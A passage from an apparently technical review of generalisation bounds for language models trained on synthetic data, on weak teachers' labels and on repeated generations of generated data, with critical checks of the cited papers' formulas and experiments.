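I(S′;W) ≤ I(P;W) + I(G;W) + H(G) − ΔI + δ.

The first two terms, called the compression bottleneck, measure what the student retains about each factor. H(G) is the entropy of the generator's factor. The information gain, ΔI, is the entropy left in the generated text once the prompt's part is known. δ adjusts for how efficiently the generator uses the prompt and for later filtering of the text.

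The minus sign suggests that new information from the generator reduces overfitting, whereas the basic theorem links a larger possible gap to a different kind of information, namely what the student retains about its training examples. A generator could write a million varied, correct addition problems, and a student could learn to add while retaining almost nothing about which problems it saw. ΔI would then be large and I(S′;W) small. The new knowledge would help by making the student better at the task, and I(S′;W) does not measure that improvement.

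Subtracting ΔI also has a limited effect on the bound. Once the prompt's part is known, only the generator's part can vary, so for text and other discrete data ΔI cannot exceed H(G). A larger information gain can at most cancel the H(G) that the proof added, so it cannot bring the bound below I(P;W) + I(G;W) + δ.

The limit can also be too low. Suppose P and G are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, the "text" is their sum, and the student records only whether the sum is odd. The student carries 0.693 nats about the text but nothing about either flip alone, while the formula gives a limit of 0.35 nats. As in the matching-coins example, adding the factors separately misses information that they reveal only together. Replacing I(G;W) with I(G;W|P) in the compression terms fixes this step. Gan and Liu also assume that the text affects the student only through G. That assumption would exclude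 this example, but a student trained on the text can also learn from the part that comes from the prompt.

They define the benefit of synthetic data as the information a student retains about the real examples when it trains on them, minus I(S′;W). They prove that an upper bound on this benefit rises with ΔI, but a higher upper bound does not guarantee any benefit.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on text that GPT-4o generated from prompts containing 3, 10 or 20 real examples. Another language model rated GPT-2's answers.

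| Training data | Normalised rating | Dependence on the real data (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | – |
| Synthetic, 3 examples per prompt | 0.186 | 7.870 |
| Synthetic, 10 examples per prompt | 0.197 | 7.867 |
| Synthetic, 20 examples per prompt | 0.202 | 7.850 |
| Real | 0.275 | – |

The last column gives a statistical measure of dependence between the synthetic text and the real training set. Gan and Liu use it as a stand-in for ΔI, which they could not estimate directly, and interpret lower dependence as a larger information gain. But dependence fell by only 0.3% while the rating rose by 8%, so the experiment is weak evidence that ΔI caused the improvement. A smaller generator, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote repetitive text that was not good enough to train GPT-2 and had a dependence of 11.4.

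### A strong student with a weak teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong pre-trained model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Researchers study it as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The student often outperforms its teacher, and researchers are trying to explain theoretically how large this improvement can be.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure loss by the KL divergence between predicted probabilities. Their first result, which has no information term, is that the student's loss on the true labels differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the two models' average disagreement on new inputs.

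A few months later, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extended it to a family of divergences and added one. If θ is the student's weights and Z its m training inputs, the expected difference between the student's loss and the teacher's is at most

a√(training disagreement) + b(I(θ;Z)/m)^(1/4),

where a and b are constants. The proof bounds disagreement on new inputs by training disagreement plus the usual √(2σ²I(θ;Z)/m). It then takes the square root of this sum, which turns the second square root into a fourth root.

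The teacher is fixed and the inputs are fresh, so the bound needs no dependence correction. But the bound shrinks slowly because of the fourth root. With 50 nats and m = 10,000, the second term is 0.27b, and halving it takes 16 times as many examples. The constants can also be very large, and they are finite only if every predicted probability stays above some positive minimum. The paper assumes only that the probabilities are above zero.

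Yao and colleagues do not compute I(θ;Z), and for a fully fine-tuned language model it could be very large. If the final weights uniquely determine the training conversations, and each conversation has 100 nats of entropy, then I(θ;Z)/m is 100 and the second term is 3.2b.

The bound still shows why a student that fits the weak labels perfectly gains nothing over its teacher as m grows. If the information per example and the training disagreement both tend to zero, both terms of the bound vanish. The bound applies in both directions, so the student's loss must then be close to the teacher's. Similarly, the two models' error rates can differ by no more than the rate at which the models disagree.

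The student must therefore disagree with its teacher to improve, but disagreement helps only where the teacher is wrong. In a regression setting, the earlier paper proves that, under further assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. This extends a known result for squared loss, which has a geometric explanation. Suppose the student's possible predictions form a convex set that contains the truth, and the teacher's predictions lie outside it. The student's best fit is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, which is always closer to the truth than the teacher is. The student improves because it cannot represent some of the teacher's errors. A student flexible enough to fit those errors loses this advantage, which is one reason to stop training early.

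Yao and colleagues compared training losses on GPT-2 models that judged whether responses were harmless or helpful. The teacher, the student and the final test each used a separate set of 4,000 examples, and the student trained for one epoch. With the original weak labels, most losses performed about as well as standard cross-entropy, and those that included the reverse KL divergence were often slightly better. When the researchers flipped 10–40% of the labels, the squared Hellinger distance, which stays bounded when a label is wrong, was the most reliable. The experiments did not test the information term.

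### Repeated training on generated data

Models increasingly train on data from earlier models, either deliberately or because generated material is common online. Some experiments found that quality collapsed over successive generations of models, while others avoided this by keeping enough real data. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a generalisation bound for this repeated training without using mutual information.

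In the main setting, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the original real dataset, and the latest model generates the rest. After i generations, a learner trains on this mix. The generalisation gap is the difference between the learner's expected loss on real data and its average loss on the mix. The usual theorem for independent examples does not apply because the synthetic examples all depend on the same real ones.

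To handle this, Fu and colleagues define recursive stability as how far the output distribution moves when one real example is changed and the whole loop is rerun. This plays the role of the dependence correction. If the distance is a KL divergence of at most γ, Feldman and Steinke's stability argument shows that the generated data carry at most γn information about n independent real examples.

Their bound adds terms for recursive stability, for the learner's own uniform stability and for sampling error to a term for the drift between generations. For a loss between 0 and 1, the drift term is

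2d·(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α,

where d is the total variation distance between the data each model trains on and the data it generates. Each generation adds a new mismatch, while the real data dilute the old mismatch by a factor of 1 − α. The table shows the number that multiplies 2d.

| Share of real data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | none |
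| 1% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any fixed share of real data keeps the drift term bounded. If d = 0.01, the term never exceeds 0.2 with 10% real data, but it reaches 1 after 50 generations with no real data. However, d may fall only as 1/n^(1/4), the rate that Fu and colleagues cite for diffusion models.

Recursive stability can require much more real data. The paper proves a limit for a simplified transformer that learns "in context": its weights stay fixed, and it labels new inputs using the examples in its prompt. Those labels then become examples for the next generation. Changing one real example can alter the output by an amount proportional to

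(1 − α)ⁱ·B^((i+1)L)/(2n + 1),

where L is the number of layers and B = (1 + 2b)·exp(2b), with b a limit on the size of the attention weights. To stop this from growing over many generations, α must be at least 1 − B^(−L). The table gives that share for six layers, the depth that Fu and colleagues use as an example.

| Limit on attention weights, b | Real data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
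| 1 | more than 99.99999% |

Fu and colleagues describe this share as constant, and it does not depend on the number of generations. But it rises with the number of layers and can be close to all of the data. With b = 0.1 and 24 layers, it is 99.99%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real loop may remain stable with a much smaller share.

They also analyse a loop that keeps all earlier data and adds a new synthetic batch in each generation. Larger batches reduce the error from finite sampling but increase the drift from the real distribution. The best batch size, relative to the real dataset, therefore grows as the real dataset gets smaller. One term in this bound contains i!·B^((i+1)L), which for six layers and b = 0.1 is about 3 × 10¹⁷ by the tenth generation. At that point the bound is far too large to help choose a batch size.
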